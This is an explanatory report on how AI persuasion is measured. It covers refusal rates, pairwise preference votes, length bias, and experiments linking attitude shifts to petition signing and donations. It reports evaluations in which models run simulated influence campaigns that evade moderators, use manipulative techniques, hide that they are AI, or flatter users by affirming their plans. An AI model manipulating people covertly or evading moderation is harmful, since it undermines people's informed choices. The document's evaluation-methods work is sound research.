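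Anthropic separates ability from willingness more clearly. It tests how well a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has no safeguards, can run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of the test used on an earlier model, describes a campaign on simulated social media, where the model has to get past moderators and opponents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, puts the helpful-only version in the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls this result inconclusive because the test seems too easy to show differences between strong models and its targets are simulated.

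This is the same model that scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused to play. The gap between the two results doesn't measure willingness, because the tests are too different and training a helpful-only version could change the model's skill as well as how readily it complies. But the contrast is a good reason not to take the zero as a sign that the model is weak at persuasion.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates how often a model manipulates from how well the manipulation works on people. In the study, 610 people either talked with the model, which was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, or read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone decide. But the two models did not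 differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Both did better than the flashcards on most measures, though Gemini 3 Pro stayed well below the company's alert threshold.

How often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't quite measure its willingness, though, because a model that accepted every task and argued honestly would have a low rate of cues but no refusals. Google DeepMind gives no refusal rate for the human study, so an outsider can't tell whether any conversations failed because the model held back. In a March post, Google DeepMind (2026) says it still treats its threshold for manipulation as exploratory. Harmful manipulation remains a misuse area in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April.

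OpenAI has moved the other way. In early 2025, according to its *Deep research* system card, it aimed to test the most dangerous known version of each model, before safety measures. At the same time, it trained its reasoning models to refuse some political persuasion tasks, and such refusals would lower a released model's score without making it less able to persuade. That April, a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the severe risks the company tracks to three areas, which don't include persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These can reduce harm, but they don't measure how persuasive a model can be.

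Some outside researchers measure willingness by itself. In APE, a test from the research organisation FAR.AI, a model talks with a simulated user and is scored only on whether it tries to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* explains that this avoids exposing anyone to harmful persuasion. The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro tried only 35% of the time.

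Close relatives of those models rarely refused to argue about the minimum wage, so willingness depends heavily on the task. A bus tax is a harmless topic, but a model could still object to Ray's claim to be human. A low score for Ray is evidence of weak persuasion only if the experimenter also reports how many chats the model refused and in how many it did something else without saying so.

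## Reading pairwise preference votes

Once a model agrees to write as Ray, researchers still have to measure how persuasive its texts are. Asking people which of two texts is more persuasive is cheaper than measuring attitude shifts because it needs no control group. People also seem to be better at comparing texts than at rating them individually. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which scores built from pairwise choices were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. But these scores are easy to misread, especially as a measure of how much people's opinions changed.

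### From votes to scores

Suppose models A, B and C each play Ray, and 30 judges compare each pair of transcripts. The experimenter records the votes in a win matrix, where each row shows how many votes one model won against each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Model B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| Model C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

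The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength, s, and assumes that competitor i's chance of winning a vote against competitor j is:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Only the ratios matter, so the experimenter can set C's strength to 1. B beat C by 20 votes to 10, so B's strength is 2. A beat B by the same margin, so A's strength is 4. The formula predicts that A will win 4/5 of its votes against C, which is 24 out of 30, as in the table.

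Real votes rarely fit this neatly. If A had beaten C by only 18 votes to 12, no three strengths would reproduce every result. The usual method is then to choose the strengths that give each model the total number of wins it actually had. Under those strengths, A would beat B about 18 times instead of 20, and C about 20 times instead of 18.

Papers often report the natural logarithm of the strength, θ, because the chance of winning then depends only on the gap between two scores:

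P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

In the example, A scores 1.39, B 0.69 and C 0. A gap of 0.69 always gives the higher scorer a 67% chance of winning a vote, and a gap of 1.39 gives it an 80% chance. Chatbot leaderboards use larger numbers for the same thing. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare assistants that AI agents had trained. On their scale, a gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes.

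Adding the same number to every score changes none of these chances. Three models that moved nobody could therefore get the same scores as three that each moved residents by about 10 points.

The formula also assumes that A's record against B and B's record against C determine A's chance against C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Votes between closely related models were more one-sided than their scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their records against other models. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact odds.

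### Debates on assigned political sides

Robinson and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to two sets of results from the same 192 debates about how far government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other 144 times, students debated models 36 times, and students debated each other 12 times. Each sentence counted as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why or conceding.

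For each vote, a judge read two four-turn excerpts from different debates. Speaker A was on the same political side in both, and the judge chose which Speaker A "presented the more persuasive arguments" or called it a tie. Every pair of debaters appeared in six pairs of excerpts, and seven people judged each pair of excerpts. This gave 42 judgements for each of the 231 pairs of debaters, or 9,702 in total.

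The other set of results came from the formal rule about conceding or withdrawing opening claims. A debate ended in a draw if nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a student took part.

| | Votes | Formal rule | Expected in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the nine machine set-ups | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Average rank of the 13 students | 16.0 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Students in the top ten | 1 | 5 | 5.9 |
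| Best student's rank | 10 | 1 | – |

The machines' lead was much smaller under the formal rule, but they still ranked higher than the students on average. The paper's text says humans took six of the top ten places, but its ranking shows only five (first, sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth). More than half of the debaters were students, so even six would be about what chance would give.

The two rankings also agree more than Robinson and colleagues' phrase "consistent decoupling" suggests. Both rankings put 62% of all pairs of debaters in the same order, and their rank correlation is about 0.40. Some debaters did place very differently in the two rankings. The student who won under the formal rule came 15th in the votes, and Grok 3's most elaborate set-up came second in the votes but 14th under the formal rule.

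### Weaknesses of the formal ranking

Each model judged whether it had lost, so a model could avoid defeat by never conceding, and a polite one might concede too easily. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a neutral adjudicator. Some prompts may have made the problem worse because they ranked conceding and withdrawing a claim as the least persuasive moves.

Models may also be poor judges of whether they have lost a debate. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could keep up a convincing debate but couldn't show that they understood deeper features of the debate, such as whether a claim had supporting premises.

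GPT-4o labeled the moves in debates with students. On a test of 60 sentences, it scored only about 0.6 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Many of the errors matter less because they confused two types of question, and a question can't end a debate.

The small number of debates is a bigger problem for the students' ranks. Students took part in 48 debates, an average of fewer than five each, compared with 36 for each machine set-up. One or two different results could have moved a student several places. The plain version of Mistral Medium, which came second under the formal rule, never faced a student.

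The study was exploratory and reports no confidence intervals for either ranking. It supports the conclusion that the machines' lead depends on the measure, but it doesn't show that the students argued better.

Neither ranking measures attitude shift. The judges never gave their own views on government intervention, and a debater who concedes an assigned position hasn't necessarily changed their mind. The study also had no free-writing condition, so it can't show who would have written the best unconstrained argument. Some of the students said they didn't know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, which would make it hard to play either part.

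### A more detailed persona

One comparison in the study comes closer to testing a persona. Each of the three models debated in three set-ups: a plain one, one where several software agents drafted and selected sentences, and one that added a database of political arguments to those agents. In the third set-up, the model also received a detailed persona, with values, policy positions and a style of speaking, and an instruction to stay in character.

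| Model | Rank in votes without the detailed persona | With it | Formal rank without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

All three models did better in the votes when given the persona and the database, but two did worse under the formal rule. The persona may have helped in the votes, but the database examples may also have helped by supplying better arguments. An experimenter would need to add each one separately to distinguish their effects. The small changes in rank could also be noise.

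### Why judges can disagree and the ranking still hold

The judges in this study often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.188. If the two options were equally popular, two judges would agree about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Yet the overall ranking was stable, because counting many votes cancels out much of the disagreement. Suppose every judge has a 60% chance of picking the better of two debaters. Two judges will then agree only 52% of the time, but the better debater will win a majority of 42 independent votes nearly nine times in ten. Each debater in the study took part in 882 judgements, spread over 21 opponents. The votes weren't fully independent, since seven people read the same excerpts, but there were enough to separate strong debaters from weak ones.

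Other experiments show the same pattern. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Single votes favoured the higher level only 66.9% of the time, but the rankings from the combined votes had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order.

Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters separately for different groups of judges. The left-leaning judges' ranking reversed only 3% of the pairs in the overall ranking, and the right-leaning judges' ranking reversed 11%. The ranking from judges over 70 reversed 22%, but there were only 58 of them. Larger groups tend to match the overall ranking more closely because it includes more of their votes. Left-leaning judges cast almost half of all the votes, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one.

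A stable ranking can still be wrong about persuasion. If all the groups prefer longer or more polished text, they will agree on a ranking that reflects length or polish. More votes will make that ranking more precise, but not a better measure of persuasiveness.

### The 83% result

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes it. For each of 100 posts, Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, paired a human comment from an award-winning exchange with a comment by GPT-3.5. Three American crowdworkers read each pair and chose the comment "more likely to change the opinion holder's view". At least two of the three chose GPT-3.5's comment in 83 of the 100 pairs.

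The model had no persona and was told only that it had one chance to change the poster's view, so this is close to a test of unconstrained writing. But the judges were guessing what would persuade someone else, as Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge. The human commenters had changed the poster's view, while nobody knows whether GPT-3.5 would have done so. Some of the human comments may also have come from the middle of a longer exchange, because the researchers included a successful commenter's earlier comments in the thread as well as the last one. Such a comment could look weak on its own.

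Majority voting can make a preference look stronger than it is. If each of three judges independently picks GPT-3.5 with probability p, it wins the majority when all three choose it or exactly two do:

P(majority) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.74, this is 0.405 + 0.427, or about 83%. A model could therefore win 83% of the pairs with 74% of the single votes. With seven independent judges per pair, 67% of the single votes would be enough. Robinson and colleagues avoided this problem by counting single votes.

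In the Reddit study, however, the judges' choices were far from independent. All three usually chose the same comment (reported alpha 0.79). With that much agreement, GPT-3.5's share of individual votes must have been between about 80% and 86%, so majority voting probably changed this result little. Majority voting would matter much more in a study where the judges agreed as little as they did in the political debates.

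The two studies may differ so much because the Reddit judges always compared a person with GPT-3.5, whose style was easy to recognise. Nearly all of its comments expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases like "I understand your perspective". The judges in the debate study also compared many pairs of similar debaters, including different set-ups of the same model, and they could call a tie.

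### A win rate is not an effect size

An 83% win rate doesn't measure how many points an argument would move anyone. Suppose one argument for the bus tax shifts residents by 7.2 points and another by 7. If the first is noticeably better written, it might win 95% of the votes. Two other arguments might shift residents by 9 and 5 points but split the votes 55 to 45 because they appeal to different tastes.

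Converting an attitude shift into a win rate shows how different the two measures are. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and one argument leaves its readers 3 points more supportive, on average, than another. If we pick one reader of each at random, the reader of the more persuasive argument will be more supportive only about 53% of the time. For that figure to reach 83%, the arguments' average effects would have to differ by about 34 points, which is more than twice the 13.9 points by which the unrestricted AI shifted attitudes in its contest with expert debaters.

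A win rate can be so much higher because a judge sees both texts together. Even a tiny difference between them is easy to notice side by side, while the difference in attitudes has to stand out from all the other reasons people disagree about a tax.

### Length and presentation

Judges tend to pick the longer text. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's own assistant scored 1,182 points, and the best assistant trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. When Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the scores were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

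This doesn't prove that length itself won the votes, since a longer answer may be more useful. *JudgmentBench* offers stronger evidence, because Yang and colleagues changed the length deliberately. In their original comparisons, the text meant to be better was almost always longer. They then had the model rewrite the other text to be the longer of the two, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The share of votes for the text meant to be better fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

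If being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two-thirds of the better text's original lead over an even split. Some of that may reflect real quality, because a longer legal document can cover more points, and rewriting the text could have improved it in other ways. A longer persuasive argument can also contain more claims, so a judge who prefers it isn't necessarily mistaken.

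The preference for longer answers varies in size, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest one. Using models as judges instead of people doesn't solve the problem, because the model judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured longer answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points more than people did. A preference for length can also hide serious faults. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the medical answers that won votes were longer, but answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety.

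Limits like Ray's would remove much of this advantage. A wordy model could win most votes when it argues freely, then lose its lead when it has to write two or three sentences at a time, even if its effect on attitudes stayed the same. The five-sentence cap in the political debates left less room for differences in length, but it didn't limit the number of words.

Presentation also influences votes. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, an answer with one standard deviation more list items than its rival had about 34% higher odds of winning (95% interval 13% to 62%). *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a comparison site run by the French government, warns that people may favour confident or conversational answers over more cautious ones of equal quality.

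Robinson and colleagues think this kind of polish explains why the machines did well in the votes, which is plausible because students had to write their replies during the debate. But they didn't test this by giving judges more and less fluent versions of the same argument, so the evidence that fluency itself decides votes is weaker than the evidence that length does.

### Order and agreement

The order in which people read two arguments can also affect which one they choose, though the evidence is mixed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side in 63% of debates when it spoke first and in 41% when it spoke second. But in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people who compared two chatbot answers chose the second almost exactly half the time. The model judges in that study favoured the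 second answer, while those in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first.

Experimenters can cancel out an overall preference for the first or second option by randomising the order. Dönmez and Falenska did this, so order is unlikely to explain the 83%.

Agreement with the conclusion is harder to deal with. The Reddit judges also said whether they agreed with each comment, and the table compares the majority's answers with its choices.

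| Comment the judges agreed with | Pairs | Chose the human comment | Chose GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Only the human comment | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Only GPT-3.5's comment | 33 | 2 | 31 |

When the judges agreed with only one comment in a pair, they chose it in 37 of 42 pairs. They may have picked the argument whose conclusion they already agreed with. But they gave their opinions after reading the comments, so a good argument could also have persuaded them.

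Whether the judges agreed with a comment can't explain the whole result. In the 58 pairs where they agreed with both comments or with neither, GPT-3.5's comment still won 49 times, or 84%. Something else about its comments must have appealed to the judges, and the study can't show whether that was the reasoning, the style or the friendly tone.

The position a model has to defend can also affect the votes its arguments get. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, but that their arguments against those positions tended to be rated higher for quality in pairwise comparisons. If that holds more widely, assigning a model a position it disagrees with could raise its preference score while making it less persuasive.

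## Checking whether rated persuasiveness predicts changed attitudes and behaviour

Preference votes would still be useful if the arguments that win them also tended to change minds. A resident who reads Ray's case for the bus tax may find it persuasive, then come to support the tax more, then sign a petition for it. But she could also stop after any of these steps, or sign without changing her opinion. Health researchers were debating whether messages that people find persuasive also change their attitudes long before chatbots could persuade people, because public health campaigns often choose between draft advertisements by asking people which one seems more persuasive.

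### Picking the more effective message

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with data on both each message's perceived persuasiveness and its actual effect on its audience. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs. This was not significantly better than chance, although the plausible range runs from about 50% to 66%. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank by rating and their rank by actual effect was −0.05, practically zero.

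The judges had a hard task because competing messages usually differ little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, estimated the typical difference between two message designs as a correlation of about 0.10. That is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points if opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25. The design that does better on average can also do worse in a new setting.

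Small differences are hard for experiments to detect too. If two leaflets' true effects differ by 2.5 points and 100 people read each, the better leaflet will come out ahead in the experiment only about 76% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore seem wrong about a quarter of the time. The 58% probably understates how good people are at spotting the better message, but there is still little reason to rely on their choice when two arguments are about equally persuasive.

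### Persuadable people and persuasive messages

Defenders of ratings cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail that combined 40 results. After correcting for measurement error, it found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes.

This finding compares people, so it doesn't contradict O'Keefe's result, which compares messages. Suppose three residents read leaflet A and three others read leaflet B. Each resident rates their leaflet's persuasiveness from 0 to 100, and the experimenter records how many points their support for the tax rises.

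| | Three readers' ratings | Average rating | Their changes in support | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 80, 60, 40 | 60 | 9, 5, 1 | 5 |
| Leaflet B | 70, 50, 30 | 50 | 11, 7, 3 | 7 |

Across the six readers, ratings and changes have a correlation of 0.83, twice as high as the one in the meta-analysis. But leaflet B changed more minds even though leaflet A has the higher average rating. An experimenter who chose the leaflet by its rating would have picked the less persuasive one.

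O'Keefe suggests that the ratings may reflect the readers more than the messages. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker dismisses it. If only the first smoker quits, ratings will predict quitting even if the advertisement affected neither of them.

The first of the defenders' two replies concerns cause and effect. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys about fear-based messages, with 202 and 204 people. The data fitted better with the idea that finding a message effective leads to persuasion than with the reverse. But each survey was taken at a single point in time, so it is weak evidence about cause. Even if the direction is right, it doesn't follow that the higher-rated of two messages will persuade more people.

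The other reply comes from a randomised trial reported in *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*. Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues showed 1,514 American adolescents either vaping prevention advertisements or control videos. Each participant watched three at each of three visits over three weeks. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted advertising that discusses the dispute, advertisements that seemed more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

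This is better evidence than data from a single point in time, because the ratings came first and people were randomly assigned to watch either the advertisements or control videos. But telling a vaping advertisement from an unrelated video is easier than telling which of two good advertisements will work better, and comparing models is closer to the second task. A model's top rank in the votes Robinson and colleagues collected is therefore weak evidence that it would have changed the most minds.

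The wording of the question may also matter. Some health researchers distinguish between asking viewers whether a message is convincing and asking whether it makes them want to quit smoking. The second question could better predict what viewers will do, because it is about their own behaviour.

One type of rating did predict attitude change in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments with AI, which asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Versions of the conversation with higher ratings tended to change attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 across 15 versions and 0.85 across eight. These correlations compare versions rather than individuals, as O'Keefe recommends. People may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds, but a rating can be a useful stand-in for attitude change even if it is partly a result of it. However, the ratings were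 not useful for predicting petition signing, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.16.

### Persuading an invented character

In some experiments, the persuadee plays a character and reports that character's change of view. Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues (2025), in *Should I go vegan*, recruited 22 persuadees and 11 persuaders. Each persuadee played a character with one of three everyday dilemmas: whether to buy an electric car, whether to go to graduate school or whether to become vegan. One character, Ethan, was a 34-year-old teacher who liked the idea of an electric car but worried about the cost.

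Each persuadee talked to a human persuader about one dilemma and to GPT-4 about another. GPT-4 had to hide that it was an AI, avoid bullet points and keep each message to five sentences, and the researchers delayed its replies by 10 to 15 seconds. Nearly all the persuadees still recognised it as an AI. Before and after each of the 42 conversations, they rated from 1 to 10 how likely their character was to take the step in question.

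| Average per conversation | Human persuaders | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the character's likelihood of acting | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Pleasantness, from the persuadee's rating | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Words written | 100 | 400 |
| Sentences containing an argument | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Sentences of practical help | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Questions about the persuadee | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Human persuaders were better than language models at finding out about the character. The researchers had GPT-4 reconstruct each character from the persuadee's side of the conversation, and its reconstructions were closer to the original description when the persuader was human. The gap was clear for graduate school (71.6 against 65.1 on a measure of similarity in meaning) but negligible for electric cars (73.4 against 72.8).

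Conversations with more questions tended to be less persuasive, with a correlation of −0.46 across all the conversations. This doesn't show that the questions put people off, because the human persuaders who asked more questions also gave less practical help. The human persuaders wrote only a sentence or two at a time and had to type everything themselves, and some looked up facts during the chat.

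The ratings don't show whether the messages would change people's attitudes or behaviour, because nobody was reporting their own opinion. The person playing Ethan estimated how a man with two children and a moderate income would react to an argument. A long, well-informed message may seem like it should persuade such a man, so the estimate resembles the Reddit judges' guesses about what would persuade a poster. Chockkalingam and colleagues acknowledge that people who really faced these dilemmas might have responded differently.

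The difference of 0.6 points could also be noise. It comes from 21 conversations of each kind, and the paper gives no confidence interval. If the changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.5. The study had no control conversation, so some of the rise may come from simply talking about the dilemma. The description of GPT-4 as more empathetic is based mainly on the pleasantness ratings, and people can find a conversation pleasant without feeling understood.

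### Changing minds and getting signatures

A measured change in someone's own attitude is much better evidence of persuasion than a rating of persuasiveness, but it may still poorly predict what that person will do. The most direct test of this with AI is a set of petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The petitions were about causes such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs.

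The conversations affected both attitudes and behaviour. In the first experiment, petition signing rose by 12.8 percentage points, and people gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, signing rose by 19.7 points and support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. So a researcher who had measured only attitudes could have correctly inferred that talking to the AI had some effect on behaviour.

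The attitude results were much less useful for choosing between versions of the AI. In the first experiment, which tested 15 versions (five models with three types of prompt each), the correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. But with so few versions, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlations alone can't rule out a fairly strong link.

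Comparing the prompts gives firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, a prompt to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for persuasion prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But they raised signing by similar amounts, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and where they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

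Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason when they separated people by their initial views. Attitudes changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A resident who dislikes the bus tax might move from 20 to 35 on the scale after hearing Ray's facts and still not want to sign. Her neighbour, who started at 85, may only need to be asked. This analysis was exploratory, but it would explain why information helped with one outcome and not the other.

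Older research suggests the opposite. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies, which covered 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the result depends on how much the messages differ. When two leaflets make the same request in slightly different words, there may be no reason for one to change opinions and the other to produce action. The petition experiments compared very different approaches, one that explained an issue and one that extracted a series of small commitments. Typical message variations also have small average effects, so the effects on attitudes and behaviour could look similar partly because both are close to zero. Attitude shifts are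 a reasonable first guide to which wording of an argument will affect behaviour, but a poor guide to whether an informative model will get more signatures than a pushy one.

### Convincing advice that left donations unchanged

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured a decision about money as well as a rating. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of partner they had.

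The AI's advantage shrank as the questions came closer to behaviour.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How convincing was the advice?" | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| "How much did the advice change your mind?" | 2.92 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | About −0.11 |

The first difference is large. The second only just reached significance (P = 0.048), and it was no longer significant among people who believed their human partner was human. Only 64% believed this. The difference in donations was not significant, and people who received no advice gave £30.40 on average. Someone who read only the ratings would have expected the AI to have much more influence than it did.

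This seems to conflict with the experiment in which an AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. The advice experiment was large enough to detect a similar effect as a share of the money available. Its results imply that, compared with no advice, the AI's effect on donations was between a £10 decrease and a £1 increase, so any increase was probably no more than about 1% of the prize. In the canvasser experiment, the AI raised donations by 17% of a £1 bonus.

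The most likely explanation is that only one of the two AIs was trying to raise money. ChatGPT-5.5's instructions included a description of the lottery and a direction to stay on the subject, but no preference for larger donations. People may have found its advice convincing because it made them comfortable with what they already planned to do. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and the amount people first planned to give accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

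Earlier work that Maier and colleagues describe also suggests that the goal matters. In one experiment, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. Unlike the charity advice, that advice pushed in a definite direction.

The AI also faced very different human rivals in the two donation experiments. The canvassers were professionals with a target, while the human advisers were ordinary participants without one. These advisers wrote 65 words per conversation and the AI wrote 525, so it was not hard for the AI to outscore them on how convincing the advice was. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so there was little reason for people advised by the AI to give more or less than those advised by humans.

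The control groups also differed. In the canvasser experiment, the control group had an unrelated conversation. In the advice experiment, it had no conversation, and only the other participants stated how much they planned to give. Writing down a plan may have made people more likely to stick to it. The models, charities and sums of money also differed, and neither experiment varied the AI's goal while keeping everything else the same. The goal is therefore a good but unproven explanation.

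In the advice experiment, the researchers also asked ChatGPT-5.5 outside a conversation how to split the £97 prize, and it gave all of it to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation with real people, it suggested giving little more than a third of that. The model's answers in isolation were therefore a very poor guide to what it would recommend in conversation.

### Effects outside a paid study

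Researchers also disagree about how much laboratory effects would matter in ordinary life. The case that they would matter is strongest for the petitions, because the signatures went to real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, including field studies of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The AI's effects were similar to the earlier ones and often larger, although the earlier studies varied widely.

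The main counterargument is that few people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for seven minutes unpaid. Conversations in the petition study lasted that long on average, but participants were paid about £12 an hour. Suppose Ray's chat goes out to 10,000 residents and 100 stay to the end. If it raises signing by 19.7 points among those 100, it produces about 20 extra signatures, or 0.2 for every 100 people invited. Tappin, one of the researchers on the petition study, has argued separately that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion.

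This could reverse the advantage of conversation over a standalone message. GPT-4o was about one and a half times as persuasive in conversation as in a 200-word message. If twice as many people read the message as finished the conversation, which seems likely because the message is so short, the message would have the larger total effect.

Attention is less of an obstacle when people go to a chatbot themselves. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 Ipsos survey in which nearly one in five Britons turned to AI for personal advice, and other research in which many people reported following it. But their experiment shows that an assistant given no goal can give popular advice without changing the average decision. The more worrying case is an assistant that people choose to consult, but that someone has secretly told to push them in one direction. Neither study tests this outside a paid survey.

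Effects on behaviour may also fade. In the canvasser experiment, the effect on donations was no longer detectable months later. Fading matters less for a petition, which each person signs only once, than for an election or a change of diet. The actions in these studies also took little money or time, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to decisions such as whether to get vaccinated.

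The laboratory results are good evidence of what a model can do once it has someone's attention, but we can infer little from them about how many people it would influence, because the researchers paid participants for their attention. The table shows what can be concluded from each kind of result.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A text wins most preference votes | Judges like these find it more persuasive than its rivals | Whether it changes more minds, and by how much |
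| Someone playing a character reports that the character is now more likely to act | The player expects such a person to be persuaded | Whether a real person in that position would be |
| People say that advice changed their minds | They believe it influenced them | Whether their views or decisions differ from those of people who got no advice |
| Attitudes shift more than in a control group | The argument or conversation changed stated opinions by that amount | Whether the change lasts, leads to action or appears in another format |
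| More people sign or donate than in a control group | The conversation led paid participants to take that action | Whether it would lead to costlier actions, or work on people nobody pays to listen |
| More people act in a randomised trial among the general public | The campaign works in that setting, even counting those who ignore it | Whether another model, message or audience would give the same result |

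## Designing a test that compares persona-constrained and free writing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests every combination of persona and format, so estimates of how Ray's identity and the chat format affect persuasion have to come from separate studies of different models. Such an experiment would have four conditions: a written argument with and without Ray, and a chat with and without Ray. The same model would argue the same side of the same issues in all four, and a control group would see no persuasion.

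### The four cells and what to calculate

The attitude shifts in this table are invented. Each is the average change compared with a control group, in points.

| | Written argument | Ten-minute chat |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | a = 7 | c = 10 |
| Ray | b = 6 | d = 7 |

The persona effect is Ray's result minus the result without him, in the same format:

persona effect in writing = b − a = 6 − 7 = −1

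persona effect in the chat = d − c = 7 − 10 = −3

average persona effect = (−1 − 3) / 2 = −2

The format effect is the chat's result minus the written argument's, with the persona held fixed:

format effect without Ray = c − a = 10 − 7 = 3

format effect with Ray = d − b = 7 − 6 = 1

average format effect = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

The interaction is the difference between the two persona effects:

interaction = (d − c) − (b − a) = −3 − (−1) = −2

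The model loses 2 more points by playing Ray in the chat than in the written argument. An experimenter who tested only the free argument and Ray's chat would get 7 points for each, because the 3 points gained from chatting would offset the 1 point lost to the persona and the 2 lost to the interaction between persona and chat. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that neither the persona nor the chat had any effect.

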